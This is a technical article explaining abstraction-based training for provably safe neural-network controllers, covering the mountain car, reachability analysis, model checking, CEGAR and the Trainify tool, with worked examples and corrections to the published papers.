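# Abstraction-based training for verifiable deep reinforcement learning controllers

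## Why a trained neural controller is hard to prove safe

Abstraction-based training builds neural-network controllers for physical systems so that a computer can later prove how the controlled system will behave. Before training, the designer divides the system's possible states into boxes, and the network then gives one action, or one simple control law, for each box. The method draws on reinforcement learning and formal verification. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself until the rewards are high. Formal verification aims at proofs that cover every possible run of a system, whereas testing covers only a sample. A group around Min Zhang at East China Normal University in Shanghai has developed much of the method since 2021.

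### The mountain car

A standard exercise in reinforcement learning shows both how such controllers arise and why they resist proof. An underpowered car stands in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its state is a pair (p, v) of position and velocity, with p between −1.2 and 0.6 and v between −0.07 and 0.07. At every time step a controller reads the state and chooses an action a, a force that is positive to the right and negative to the left. In the version that appears in *Verisig* (2018), a paper on an early verification tool of the same name, a is a real number between −1 and 1, and the next state (p′, v′) follows from two equations:

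p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.0015a − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope. Full throttle adds 0.0015 to the velocity in one step, while gravity can subtract up to 0.0025, so a car at rest between roughly p = −0.31 and p = 0.31 rolls left even at full throttle. It has to back up the left hill first to gather speed. Equations like these, which give the next state from the current state and the action, are called the dynamics of the system. They differ slightly between versions of the task, so a proof about one version does not automatically hold for another. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a widely used implementation, the position update uses the new velocity instead of the old one, and the only actions are left, right and no force.

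The controller, or policy, is the function that maps a state to an action. Here it is a neural network made of layers of simple units (neurons). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues give the car a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches p = 0.45, so a higher total means a faster climb. In each episode the car starts in the valley, the network repeatedly picks an action, and the car moves to its next state and receives a reward. The training algorithm uses a sample of recorded steps to estimate how good the actions were, then adjusts the weights to bring the network's own values closer to that estimate. Training stops after a fixed number of episodes or once the total reward passes a threshold.

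### What a high average leaves open

A common criterion counts the continuous mountain car as solved when the average reward over 100 consecutive trials is at least 90, with each trial starting from rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, minus 0.1a² at every step, where a is the action. The experiment in *Verisig* set a stricter standard, a reward of at least 90 from every start in that range. For a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the tool proved this for all starts from −0.59 to −0.40. It could not prove it for starts between −0.60 and −0.59, and a run from −0.6 then ended with a reward of 88.

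Only about one random start in twenty falls within that sliver, so a few rewards of 88 hardly change an average over 100 trials. Losing two points does no harm on a toy problem, but a good average could hide rare collisions just as well. More trials would make missing such a collision less likely, but not impossible. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that sampling from a set of starts cannot establish that no trajectory from the set hits an obstacle.

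Checking the network by itself is also not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise from multi-step verification. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. A step-wise check tests whether any sensor reading within the range of the noise makes the network choose "forward". A multi-step check tests whether the robot ever hits anything from any allowed start. It must therefore cover the closed loop of policy and system, in which each action produces the state on which the next action depends. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every moment and still fail in the closed loop, because small errors compound over a long run. A step-wise check barely makes sense for the mountain car, since the car needs to push left early on, but the same push may keep it from climbing the hill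 later. Step-wise tools are more mature, and Marzari and colleagues find that scalability is still the main bottleneck for multi-step tools.

### Why no exact method works in general

Jin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying the closed loop to its infinitely many states, its nonlinear dynamics and the opacity of the network. Even a narrow interval of starting positions contains infinitely many states, so no program can check them one at a time. A program could follow a whole set of states at once, but nonlinear dynamics complicate the set's shape. In the mountain car's equations, the cosine turns a rectangle of states into a region with curved sides, and the next step bends that region again.

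The network makes verification harder because its formula is so deeply nested that nobody can read off from the weights which states lead to a push to the right. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n of them has 2ⁿ on-off combinations, each with its own linear rule. Most of these combinations never occur, but a verifier has to rule them out. Deciding whether a ReLU network can turn an input from one given region into an output in another is NP-complete even for a single pass, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

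Once the network controls a system in a closed loop, the question of whether the system reaches a given set of states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* using a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a program, a marker for the current line and two counters that it can raise, lower or test for zero. They construct a network that takes the line number and the two counter values as inputs and outputs their values one instruction later. The controlled system only returns this output as the next state, so the closed loop runs the program and reaches a state with the last line number exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it halts, so none can decide reachability for every closed loop.

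This proof does not depend on complicated physics, so simplifying the controlled system would not make the general problem solvable. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular controllers, especially over a limited number of steps. Verification tools attempt such proofs by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this set does not overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach.

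### Training first and verifying afterwards

The usual approach is to train the network without restriction and analyse it afterwards. The main technique, reachability analysis, starts from a set of initial states. At each control step, it computes a set containing every action the network could output for the current set of states, then a set containing every state the system could reach from there under those actions. The next step starts from this second set.

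Plain intervals make poor enclosures because they discard the link between a state and its corresponding action. Tools such as Verisig 2.0 and Polar use Taylor models instead. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) defines a Taylor model as a pair (q, I), where q is a polynomial and I is an error interval called the remainder. The pair encloses a function f on a region if f(x) lies in q(x) + I for every x in the region. At each layer of the network, Polar multiplies the pair by the weights, replaces each activation function with a polynomial and its own remainder, and passes the combined pair to the next layer. The polynomial records how the current state depends on the initial one. Verisig 2.0 takes its polynomials from Taylor expansions, so it needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Polar can use Bernstein polynomials, which only require the activation function to be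 continuous.

Taylor models lose precision through the remainder. Suppose a Taylor model encloses f with the remainder [−0.1, 0.1], and a calculation subtracts f from itself. The true difference is zero and the polynomials cancel, but interval arithmetic gives a remainder of [−0.2, 0.2] because it treats the two identical errors as independent. These losses accumulate over many layers and control steps, and earlier losses make later ones larger. A wider set of states forces the polynomial to fit the network over a larger region, where it fits less well. This widens the range of possible actions, which widens the next set of states.

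Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) show this on a system with two state variables in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, the paper that introduced the tool BBReach. The system's dynamics are x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³ and x₂′ = a, where the prime now means the rate of change, and both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9. They ran Polar for four steps. Between steps three and four, the remainder for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the remainder for the dynamics grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. In 1,000 simulated runs, the states stayed within far smaller boxes than Polar computed. Tian and colleagues conclude that most of the overestimate comes from enclosing the network.

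They chose this example to motivate a rival method, and a single system cannot show how often the errors grow so fast. Tools of this kind have since improved. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express, a later version of Polar, was faster and more precise than six other tools on benchmarks with up to 12 state variables. But the trade-off behind the example is general. According to the POLAR-Express paper, tools that track only ranges can accumulate large errors when the starting set is large or the dynamics are nonlinear, while tools that track polynomials are often slow. For its mountain car proof, *Verisig* had to split the interval of starting points into 13 pieces, because the network acts very differently from different starting points. Each of the 12 successful pieces took about 8 to 24 minutes.

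Verifying a controller only after training also leaves the engineer with little idea of what to change if the result is inconclusive. Jin and colleagues note that further training may affect the required properties unpredictably, and that the over-approximating methods handle only safety and reachability over a bounded number of steps.

### Model checking

Since 1981, computer scientists have had a more complete method, model checking, for systems with finitely many states. In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it as an algorithmic way to determine whether a model satisfies a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. When the formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, an execution that violates it.

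The model is usually a Kripke structure, which is a finite graph with a set of initial states, arrows for the possible transitions, and a label on each state that lists the facts true in it. A traffic light, for example, can be modelled as three states with arrows from red to green, green to yellow, and yellow back to red. The properties to check are broadly either safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, or liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In the lift example of *An introduction to model checking*, a safety property is that the lift never passes a floor with a pending request, and a liveness property is that it eventually serves every request.

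Two operators express most of the properties in this field. AG φ means that φ holds at every point on all paths from the current state. For the mountain car, AG (p > −1.2) is the safety property that the car never touches the left end of the track. AF φ means that φ eventually holds on all paths, so AF (p ≥ 0.45) is the liveness property that the car always reaches the hilltop. The operators can also be combined, as in AG AF red for the traffic light, which means that at every point of every run, the light will eventually be red.

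### Refining an abstraction of a fixed system

Even a finite graph can be far too large to search. Abstraction reduces its size by merging many concrete states into one abstract state. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) draws an arrow from one abstract state to another whenever some concrete state in the first has a transition to one in the second. The abstract graph then contains every real path and perhaps some extra ones. A property that holds on all its paths must hold for the real system, but a violation may occur only on an extra path.

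The traffic light shows how artefacts arise. If we merge green and yellow into one state, "go", the transition from green to yellow becomes an arrow from "go" to itself. The abstract graph then has a path that moves from red to "go" and stays there forever. This path violates AG AF red, but no real run of the light follows it, so it is a spurious counterexample.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses such failures to decide where the abstraction needs more detail. It first checks the coarse graph and stops if the property holds. Otherwise, it replays the counterexample on the concrete system, tracking which concrete states can be reached along it. In one of the paper's examples, 12 concrete states form four groups of three, and the counterexample runs through the groups in order. The replay stops at state 9 in the third group, {7, 8, 9}, because state 9 has no transition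 into the fourth group. The abstract graph has an arrow from the third group to the fourth only because state 7 has such a transition, but no run along this path reaches state 7. Splitting the third group to separate 7 from 9 removes the spurious path, and the procedure then checks the new graph.

The loop makes progress because splitting a group adds no new behaviour to the abstract graph, so once a split removes a path, later splits cannot bring it back. The splitting must also end, at the latest when each group holds a single state, because the concrete system has finitely many states. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, Clarke and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. They applied it to a Fujitsu multimedia chip with about 500 registers, which two other model checkers had failed to verify, and found a previously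 unknown bug after three refinements.

Both reasons depend on the system being finite and staying the same throughout. The continuous state space of a physical system can always be split further. Trainify, which adapts CEGAR to reinforcement learning, retrains the network after each refinement, so the system changes between checks.

### Grouping the states before training

A network trained in the usual way can give a different action at every point in its state space. If a grid of boxes is laid over that space after training and the result is passed to a model checker, the verifier has to enclose all the actions the network can give within a box to work out where the box leads. This brings back the errors of the train-then-verify route. Tian and colleagues judge that searching instead for groups of states where the trained network gives the same action is almost intractable, and with continuous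 actions there may be no two states that share one.

The Shanghai group reversed the order. In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang proposes abstracting the state space first and then training the network on the abstract states. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with the mountain car in *Learning on Abstract Domains*. When the car is at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, the network receives only the bounds of the box containing that state, which are 0 to 0.2 for position and 0 to 0.02 for velocity. Every state in the box gives the network the same input and therefore produces the same action, during training and afterwards, whatever the weights are.

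Seventy-two boxes of this size cover the car's whole state space, so evaluating the network once per box gives the controller's action in every state. The verifier doesn't need to build a Taylor model of the network or know its weights, and it has to over-approximate only the dynamics. However, the controller must apply the same action throughout a box, even where the best action changes inside it.

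## Training on a fixed grid of boxes: the 2021 method

### The grid and the network's inputs

The 2021 method uses the simplest kind of box. For each dimension i of the state, with lower bound Lᵢ and upper bound Uᵢ, the designer picks a width dᵢ and divides the range into intervals of that width. A box consists of one interval per dimension, and the list of widths (d₁, …, dₙ) is the granularity of the grid. For the mountain car, Jin and colleagues tried widths from 0.01 in position and 0.001 in velocity down to 0.00001 and 0.000001. The coarsest grid has 180 × 140 = 25,200 boxes, and the finest has about 25 billion. Jin and colleagues assume that a trained controller usually takes the same action in neighbouring states, so forcing it to do so within a small box should reduce its performance only slightly.

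In the 2021 method, each interval includes both endpoints. A car at exactly p = 0.2 therefore lies in two boxes, and the network may give a different action for each. Tian and colleagues later removed this ambiguity in BBReach with half-open intervals, l ≤ x < u, which put every state in exactly one box.

In the 2021 method, the network takes the lower and upper bounds of each interval as inputs, which doubles the input layer, from two neurons to four for the mountain car. On a uniform grid, the lower bounds alone would identify the box, because each upper bound is the lower bound plus a fixed width. The upper bounds add information only when boxes differ in size, as they do in Trainify, which splits boxes where verification fails.

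Training can visit only a small fraction of the 25 billion boxes, so the controller is still a network rather than a lookup table. The network computes its action from a box's bounds, so it also outputs actions for boxes that never came up in training, and what it learns in one box carries over to the neighbours. Whether the actions for unvisited boxes are good is checked only during verification.

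### Why existing training algorithms run almost unchanged

Jin and colleagues added the grid to three standard algorithms. Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates the total future reward of each action on a finite list and picks the action with the highest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions by training one network to choose an action and a second to estimate its value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, limiting the size of each step. All three take a vector of numbers as the state, so they work the same way whether those numbers are a position and a velocity or the bounds of a box.

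The method adds only a function that takes each exact state from the simulator and gives the network the box containing it. DQN trains as before, except that it records the boxes before and after each step instead of the exact states. The simulator still applies each action to the exact state.

Tian and colleagues describe the same arrangement as an extra layer between the input and the first hidden layer. The grid determines the layer's parameters, so the programmer freezes them, which common training software supports. Training adjusts only the weights after the frozen layer, so the jumps at the borders between boxes don't disrupt it.

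The mountain car is deterministic, but the same action in the same box can lead to different boxes, depending on where in the box the car is. At the level of boxes, the system therefore behaves as if it were partly random. For each box, the network can at best learn the action that works well on average over the states visited during training.

A grid can also be added to a network's inputs after training. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks recommend turns. They rounded the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft to a grid before the networks ran, so the analysis only had to run a network on each grid cell it reached. This requires no retraining, but the networks were not trained on rounded inputs, and the rounded controller only approximates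 the original. When a proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system as well. The 2021 method avoids this difference between the original and rounded controllers by making the grid part of the controller throughout training.

### Building the finite model

After training, a program turns the closed loop into a Kripke structure. It starts from the boxes that contain the initial states and keeps a queue of boxes still to process. For each box it does three things:

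1. It runs the network once on the bounds of the box and reads off the action a.
2. It computes a rectangle that contains the next state of every state in the box under a.
3. It adds an arrow to every grid box that the rectangle touches, and puts those it has not met before into the queue.

If the rectangle spans mᵢ intervals in dimension i, the box has m₁ × … × mₙ successors. To allow for sensor errors or an imprecise model of the physics, the user can specify a perturbation εᵢ for each dimension, and the program widens the rectangle by εᵢ at both ends before the third step. The construction ends when the queue is empty or the number of boxes reaches a preset limit.

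Only the second step requires some mathematics. Let fᵢ(s, a) be the amount by which variable i changes in one step from state s. For a box with interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], the 2021 paper takes the new interval to be

[lᵢ + min fᵢ(s, a), uᵢ + max fᵢ(s, a)]

with the minimum and maximum over all states s in the box. This is safe but can be loose when the change depends on the variable itself. Suppose a variable x between 0 and 1 loses half its value at each step. The change lies between −0.5 and 0, so the formula gives [−0.5, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5]. Trainify avoids this loss by minimising and maximising the new value as a whole.

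Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already used interval arithmetic to bound the successors of abstract states, for networks trained in the usual way. But they first had to split the state space into parts within which the network always takes the same action. Jin and colleagues describe this search in *Trainify* as computationally demanding, and laying a grid before training makes it unnecessary.

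The last step uses Spot, an existing model checker. Each box first gets a label for every fact that holds in all of its states. Spot checks properties in linear temporal logic, whose operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") act like AG and AF here because the formula must hold on every path from the start. It translates the negation of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs, then searches the model for a path that the automaton accepts. Spot needs no information about neural networks, so a faster model checker could replace it without changing the training.

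The pseudocode in Jin and colleagues' 2021 paper has a flaw. It adds an arrow only if the target box is new, which would leave out every arrow back to an earlier box. The program would still visit every reachable box, so safety checks could still work. But liveness checks depend on the missing arrows, because in a finite graph a run that never reaches its goal has to go round a loop. The paper's text and the later pseudocode in *Trainify* both add the arrow in every case. Spot also found a violation of a liveness property in one of the 2021 experiments, which suggests the actual program kept the loops.

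### Why a proof about the boxes holds for the real system

Let T(s) be the state that follows s, α(s) the box that contains s, and T#(b) the set of boxes to which box b has an arrow. The soundness theorem of Jin and colleagues states that for every box b and every state s in b,

α(T(s)) ∈ T#(b).

In words, whenever the real system moves from one box to another, the model has an arrow between them. The proof has two steps. First, T(s) lies in the computed rectangle. Each coordinate of s is at least lᵢ and changes by at least the minimum of fᵢ, so the new coordinate is at least lᵢ plus that minimum. The upper bound follows in the same way. Second, the boxes that receive arrows cover the whole rectangle, so one of them contains T(s).

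Applying the theorem at each step shows that every real run corresponds to a path through the model. Zhang therefore calls the model a simulation of the trained system. Proofs about the model carry over to the real system, as they do with abstractions of finite systems. This includes proofs of liveness properties and proofs about runs of unlimited length.

The first step of the proof depends on the network giving the same action a for every state in the box. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that the program computes the minimum and maximum correctly.

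### One step of the mountain car

The 2021 paper illustrates the construction with assumed numbers, but an example in *Trainify* can be worked through in full. The car is in the box [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02], and the network gives the action 0.001, a push to the right. In this version the action adds directly to the velocity:

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The new position is smallest when p and v are both 0 and largest when p = 0.2 and v = 0.02, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. For the velocity, cos(3p) falls from 1 at p = 0 to about 0.825 at p = 0.2. Gravity therefore subtracts 0.0025 at the left edge of the box and about 0.0021 at the right edge, which gives these extremes:

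smallest v′ = 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015

largest v′ = 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(0.6) ≈ 0.0189

The successor rectangle is [0, 0.22] × [−0.0015, 0.0189]. It crosses the grid lines at p = 0.2 and v = 0, so it touches four boxes, which combine the position interval [0, 0.2] or [0.2, 0.4] with the velocity interval [−0.02, 0] or [0, 0.02]. The rectangle also contains states that the car cannot reach. For example, the car can be at position 0 after the step only if it was at rest at position 0 before, and then its new velocity can only be −0.0015.

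Jin and colleagues print a different velocity interval, [−0.0035, 0.0165]. This is wrong because a car at (0.2, 0.02) moves to (0.22, 0.0189), and that velocity is outside the interval. The same happens away from that corner. A car at (0.19, 0.019), for example, reaches a velocity of about 0.0179. Setting the force to −0.001 instead of 0.001 and the cosine to 1 gives both printed numbers, so the likely cause is an arithmetic mistake. The mistake doesn't affect this example, because the printed rectangle touches the same four boxes. On a finer grid, such as one with a line at 0.018, the model would lack an arrow for a move the real car can make, and the soundness theorem would no longer apply.

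One of the four successors is the starting box itself, so the model has an arrow from this box back to itself and a path that stays there forever. If the box is reachable, the property AF (p ≥ 0.45), that the car always reaches the hilltop, fails on the model. No real car could follow this path, because inside the box gravity outweighs the push and the velocity drops by more than 0.001 at every step, becoming negative after at most 19 steps. The loop is an artefact of the same kind as the traffic light that stays on "go", and it is one reason proofs of liveness need very small boxes. On the finest grid for the mountain car, each box is 0.000001 high. A car at rest at p = −0.5 changes its velocity by more than 170 times that amount in a single step, whichever of the three standard actions it takes, so it leaves its box at once.

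### How the width of the boxes affects training

Smaller boxes make the model larger, but they also let the controller vary its action more. To measure the second effect, Jin and colleagues trained controllers for four tasks on three grids each. Besides the mountain car, the tasks were Pendulum (swing a pendulum up and keep it upright), CartPole (balance a pole on a moving cart) and a platoon of four cars that should drive close together without colliding. They repeated each training run ten times and tracked the average reward over five episodes.

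In Pendulum, interval width hardly affected the rewards, even when the coarse grid's intervals were ten times as wide as the fine grid's. In the mountain car and CartPole, finer grids gave higher rewards. The platoon's rewards fluctuated heavily on every grid because each collision brings a large penalty, so they are weak evidence of how granularity affects training. The published curves for this experiment show only averages over the ten training runs, without the spread between them.

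Jin and colleagues also compared controllers trained with and without a grid, using the same algorithm for both. The rewards followed similar curves. In the mountain car and platoon tasks, the controller with the grid lagged during training but eventually reached the optimal reward. They used the finest of the three grids in all four tasks, so the comparison does not show how much a grid coarse enough for quick verification would hurt training.

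The 2021 paper recommends starting with a coarse grid and refining it until the controller earns as much reward as one trained without a grid. In CartPole, a controller trained with intervals of 0.01 in all four dimensions earned much less reward than one trained without a grid. Narrowing only the intervals for the pole's angle to 0.001 closed most of the gap. The right widths therefore depend on which variables the task is sensitive to, and in 2021 the designer had to find them by trial and error.

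### What the model checker proved

Jin and colleagues then verified the four controllers on a workstation with 32 processor cores, with a limit of 10 million boxes. Without perturbation, the results were as follows:

| Task | Property | Boxes reached | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | The angle always stays within ±90° | 1,100 | 2 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is at most 0, the angular velocity is eventually at least 0 | 1,100 | 2 s | Not proved |
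| Mountain car | The velocity exceeds 0.02 whenever the position is within 0.05 of 0.2 | 1.3 million | 1,164 s | Proved |
| Mountain car | The car eventually reaches p ≥ 0.5 | 1.3 million | 1,154 s | Proved |
| CartPole | Cart and pole always stay within their limits | 10 million | 14,869 s | Stopped at the limit |
| Four-car platoon | No two cars ever collide | 10 million | 21,562 s | Stopped at the limit |

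Verification time depends mainly on the number of boxes. The program processed roughly 500 to 1,100 boxes per second in every task, although the Pendulum and platoon networks have hundreds of neurons per layer and the other two have only 32. This supports the claim that network size hardly matters for verification.

The successful proofs cover very small sets of starting states. In Pendulum, both the angle and the angular velocity start between 0 and 0.01, so the pendulum is almost upright and almost still. The proof shows that the controller can keep it upright, but doesn't cover the harder part of the task, swinging it up from below. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure of the second Pendulum property to over-approximation: one box on the violating path has both a correct successor and one in which the angular velocity is still negative.

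For the mountain car, the starting position lies between −0.5001 and −0.5, an interval 0.0001 wide. In the Farama Foundation's implementation, the car starts anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, an interval 2,000 times as wide. The proof for the narrower interval already needed 1.3 million boxes, so the number could grow less than eightfold before reaching the limit. Verisig took 8 to 24 minutes for pieces about 0.016 wide on average, while the 2021 method took 19 minutes for a piece less than a hundredth as wide. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of the task, properties and computers. But it is the closest thing to a test of the 2021 paper's claim of more efficient verification, since the paper does not run any rival tool on its tasks.

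Perturbations made the models larger, but the proofs still held. With an error of up to 0.1 in the pendulum's angular velocity, the pendulum model grew to 10,000 boxes and took 16 seconds to check. With an error of up to 0.0001 in the car's position, the car model grew to 3.9 million boxes and took about an hour to check.

Jin and colleagues call the CartPole and platoon results partially verified because Spot found no violation among the first 10 million boxes. This is not a proof, since a violation may lie in a box that Spot never reached. The search is breadth-first, so it covers everything reachable in k steps before moving on to step k + 1. Finding no violation therefore rules out failures for some number of steps, but Jin and colleagues do not report how many. Even a complete CartPole proof would have covered little of the task, because all four variables started between 0 and 0.01.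 Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard implementation, gives a starting range of −0.05 to 0.05 for each, a region with 10,000 times the volume.

The platoon has seven dimensions, and its starting region spans ten intervals in each at the widths used for training. That region alone contains 10⁷ boxes, which was the limit for the whole search. The task comes from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, who used an eight-variable version. They derived a short program of linear control laws from a trained network and proved that the program keeps the cars within a safe set of states. The program acts as a shield by replacing the network's next action whenever that action would take the cars out of this set. The network alone violated the safety property 8 times in 1,000 simulated runs, and the shield prevented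 all of these failures. Deriving the program took about ten minutes. Zhu and colleagues had a safety guarantee for a slightly larger platoon two years before the 2021 method, but it applies only to the network combined with the shield and does not extend to liveness.

### The CartPole appendix

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues tried to obtain a complete proof for CartPole by varying the grid. The property is

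G (|p| ≤ 2.4 ∧ |θ| ≤ π/15)

where p is the position of the cart and θ the angle of the pole in radians. (The main text of the paper attaches the two limits to the wrong variables.) They trained a controller on each of four grids, this time with a limit of one million boxes, and checked it against both the original angle limit of π/15, about 0.209, and a relaxed limit of 0.22:

| Widths for position, cart velocity, angle, angular velocity | Boxes reached | Limit π/15 | Limit 0.22 |
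|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 450,000 | Violation | Violation |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 510,000 | Violation | Proved |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 350,000 | Violation | Proved |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000,000 | Undecided | Undecided |

The original limit failed on three grids, and on the fourth the search ran out of boxes. Jin and colleagues point out that the violations may be spurious. The labelling rule adds to the problem, because a box that straddles the limit counts as a violation even if the pole stays on the safe side. The relaxed limit was proved in about 13 minutes on the second grid and 8 minutes on the third.

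The relaxed limit is 12.6°, slightly above the π/15 (12°) at which Gymnasium ends the episode because the pole has tipped too far. The two proofs therefore guarantee that the pole never tips beyond 12.6°, but they don't show whether it ever passes 12°.

The table also cannot show why the finer grids did better. A new grid means new inputs and a newly trained network, so both the controller and the precision of the model change from one row to the next. The third grid is finer than the second, yet its controller reached fewer boxes. Jin and colleagues expected a property proved on one grid to hold on finer ones. It did hold on the third grid, but the fourth was too large to check. Each refinement also narrowed the intervals along a whole dimension, including in parts of the state space where the model checker had found nothing wrong.

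## Trainify: refining the grid where verification fails

Jin and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by suggesting that counterexamples from the model checker could guide the learning. A year later they built this into Trainify, a tool that adapts CEGAR to training. It starts with large boxes and splits only those where a property fails.

### Training and checking in a loop

The user supplies the dynamics, a starting width for each dimension and a list of properties. Trainify then repeats four steps:

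1. It trains the network on the current boxes, as in the 2021 method.
2. It builds the Kripke structure of the closed loop.
3. It checks every property on this structure and stops if all of them hold.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the boxes where a property fails with smaller ones and returns to the first step.

Jin and colleagues describe a check after every training episode. In 2021 a single check of the mountain car took about 19 minutes, so checking this often is practical only while there are few boxes, which is the main reason to start with a coarse grid. The loop stops as soon as the properties hold, whatever the reward, so a car that always reaches the hilltop would pass even if it were slow.

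Trainify almost certainly continues training from the current weights after a split, although published descriptions disagree. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) write in *VESPA*, a paper on repairing decision-tree controllers, that Trainify retrains the network from scratch. But Jin and colleagues write that training resumes on the refined boxes, and Zhang writes that it continues. Resuming is simple because the network takes two numbers per dimension however many boxes there are, so the old weights still fit. If a check follows every episode, retraining from scratch would also leave each network with only one episode of training.

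### Finding the box for a state

At every training step, the program must find the box that contains the current state. On a uniform grid, this takes one division per dimension. If the position intervals start at −1.2 and are 0.2 wide, a car at 0.19 is 1.39 above the lower end, and 1.39 / 0.2 = 6.95, so the car is in the seventh interval. Once Trainify has split some boxes, their widths differ and this division no longer finds the right box.

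Trainify therefore stores the boxes in an R-tree, a data structure for indexing objects in several dimensions. The leaves hold the boxes, and each branch above them stores the smallest rectangle that encloses everything below it. To find the box that contains a state, the program starts at the top and follows only the branches whose rectangles contain the state.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, 20 boxes form five columns and four rows. The top of the tree has two rectangles, one for the first two columns and one for the other three. The second rectangle leads to three smaller ones, each with four boxes. Finding a state in the last three columns takes at most nine comparisons (two, then three, then four), whereas searching a plain list could take 20. The advantage grows with the number of boxes. When a box splits, the program replaces it with the pieces and updates the tree.

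The program also uses the R-tree to find all boxes that overlap a given rectangle when it draws the arrows of the Kripke structure. The soundness argument for the uniform grid still applies, because it requires only that each box has one action and an arrow to every box its successor rectangle touches. The look-ups make training slightly slower than conventional training.

### Properties about all paths

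The 2021 method used linear temporal logic. Trainify uses ACTL, the part of computation tree logic (CTL) that makes claims only about all paths. Its formulas follow two rules:

Φ ::= true | false | a | ¬a | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | Φ₁ ∨ Φ₂ | A φ

φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ R Φ₂

Here a is a basic fact such as p > 0.45, Φ describes a state, and φ describes a path. The formula A φ means φ holds on every path from the current state. X Φ means Φ holds at the next state. Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") means Φ₂ holds at some point and Φ₁ holds up to then. Φ₁ R Φ₂ ("release") means Φ₂ holds up to and including the point where Φ₁ first holds, or forever if Φ₁ never does. F Φ is short for true U Φ, and G Φ is short for false R Φ.

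Full CTL also has an operator E, which means "on at least one path". EF (p > 0.45) means that the car can reach the hilltop on some path. Properties about all paths carry over to the real system because the Kripke structure has a counterpart of every real path. But a property that needs only one path may hold because of an extra path that no real run follows, so ACTL leaves E out. ACTL also allows negation only in front of basic facts, because the negation of AF (p > 0.45) would mean that some path never reaches the hilltop. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the longer journal version of the CEGAR paper, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues state that true formulas carry over for ACTL*, a larger logic that includes ACTL.

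If a box crosses the boundary of a condition, neither the condition nor its negation holds throughout the box. For example, one mountain car property requires the velocity to exceed 0.02 whenever the position is within 0.05 of 0.2. In ACTL this is AG (¬near ∨ v > 0.02), where "near" means the position is in that range. A box with positions from 0.1 to 0.2 is half inside the range. For the proof to be sound, ¬near may count as true only in boxes entirely outside the range.

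### Dropping the dimensions a property does not mention

After many splits, the model of a system with many dimensions may be too large to check. Trainify therefore adds a second abstraction, taken from the original CEGAR paper by Clarke and colleagues. It keeps only the dimensions that occur in the property Φ and merges boxes that have the same intervals in those dimensions. For AF (p > 0.45), it merges the 72 large boxes that cover the mountain car's state space into nine position intervals.

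Let K be the original Kripke structure, K̂ the smaller one, and α(b) the merged state that contains box b. K̂ has an arrow from α(b) to α(c) whenever K has an arrow from b to c. A merged state is a starting state if one of its boxes is. Each merged state keeps only the labels that occur in Φ. If Φ holds in K̂, it also holds in K by the soundness theorem.

Jin and colleagues omit the proof because they consider it straightforward. Every arrow in K has a counterpart in K̂, so removing the unused dimensions turns every path in K into a path in K̂. Boxes that merge agree on every fact in Φ, because those facts depend only on the remaining dimensions. K̂ therefore contains every path of K with the same relevant facts in the same order, so an ACTL formula that holds on all paths of K̂ also holds in K. The soundness theorem for the boxes then implies that the formula holds in the real system.

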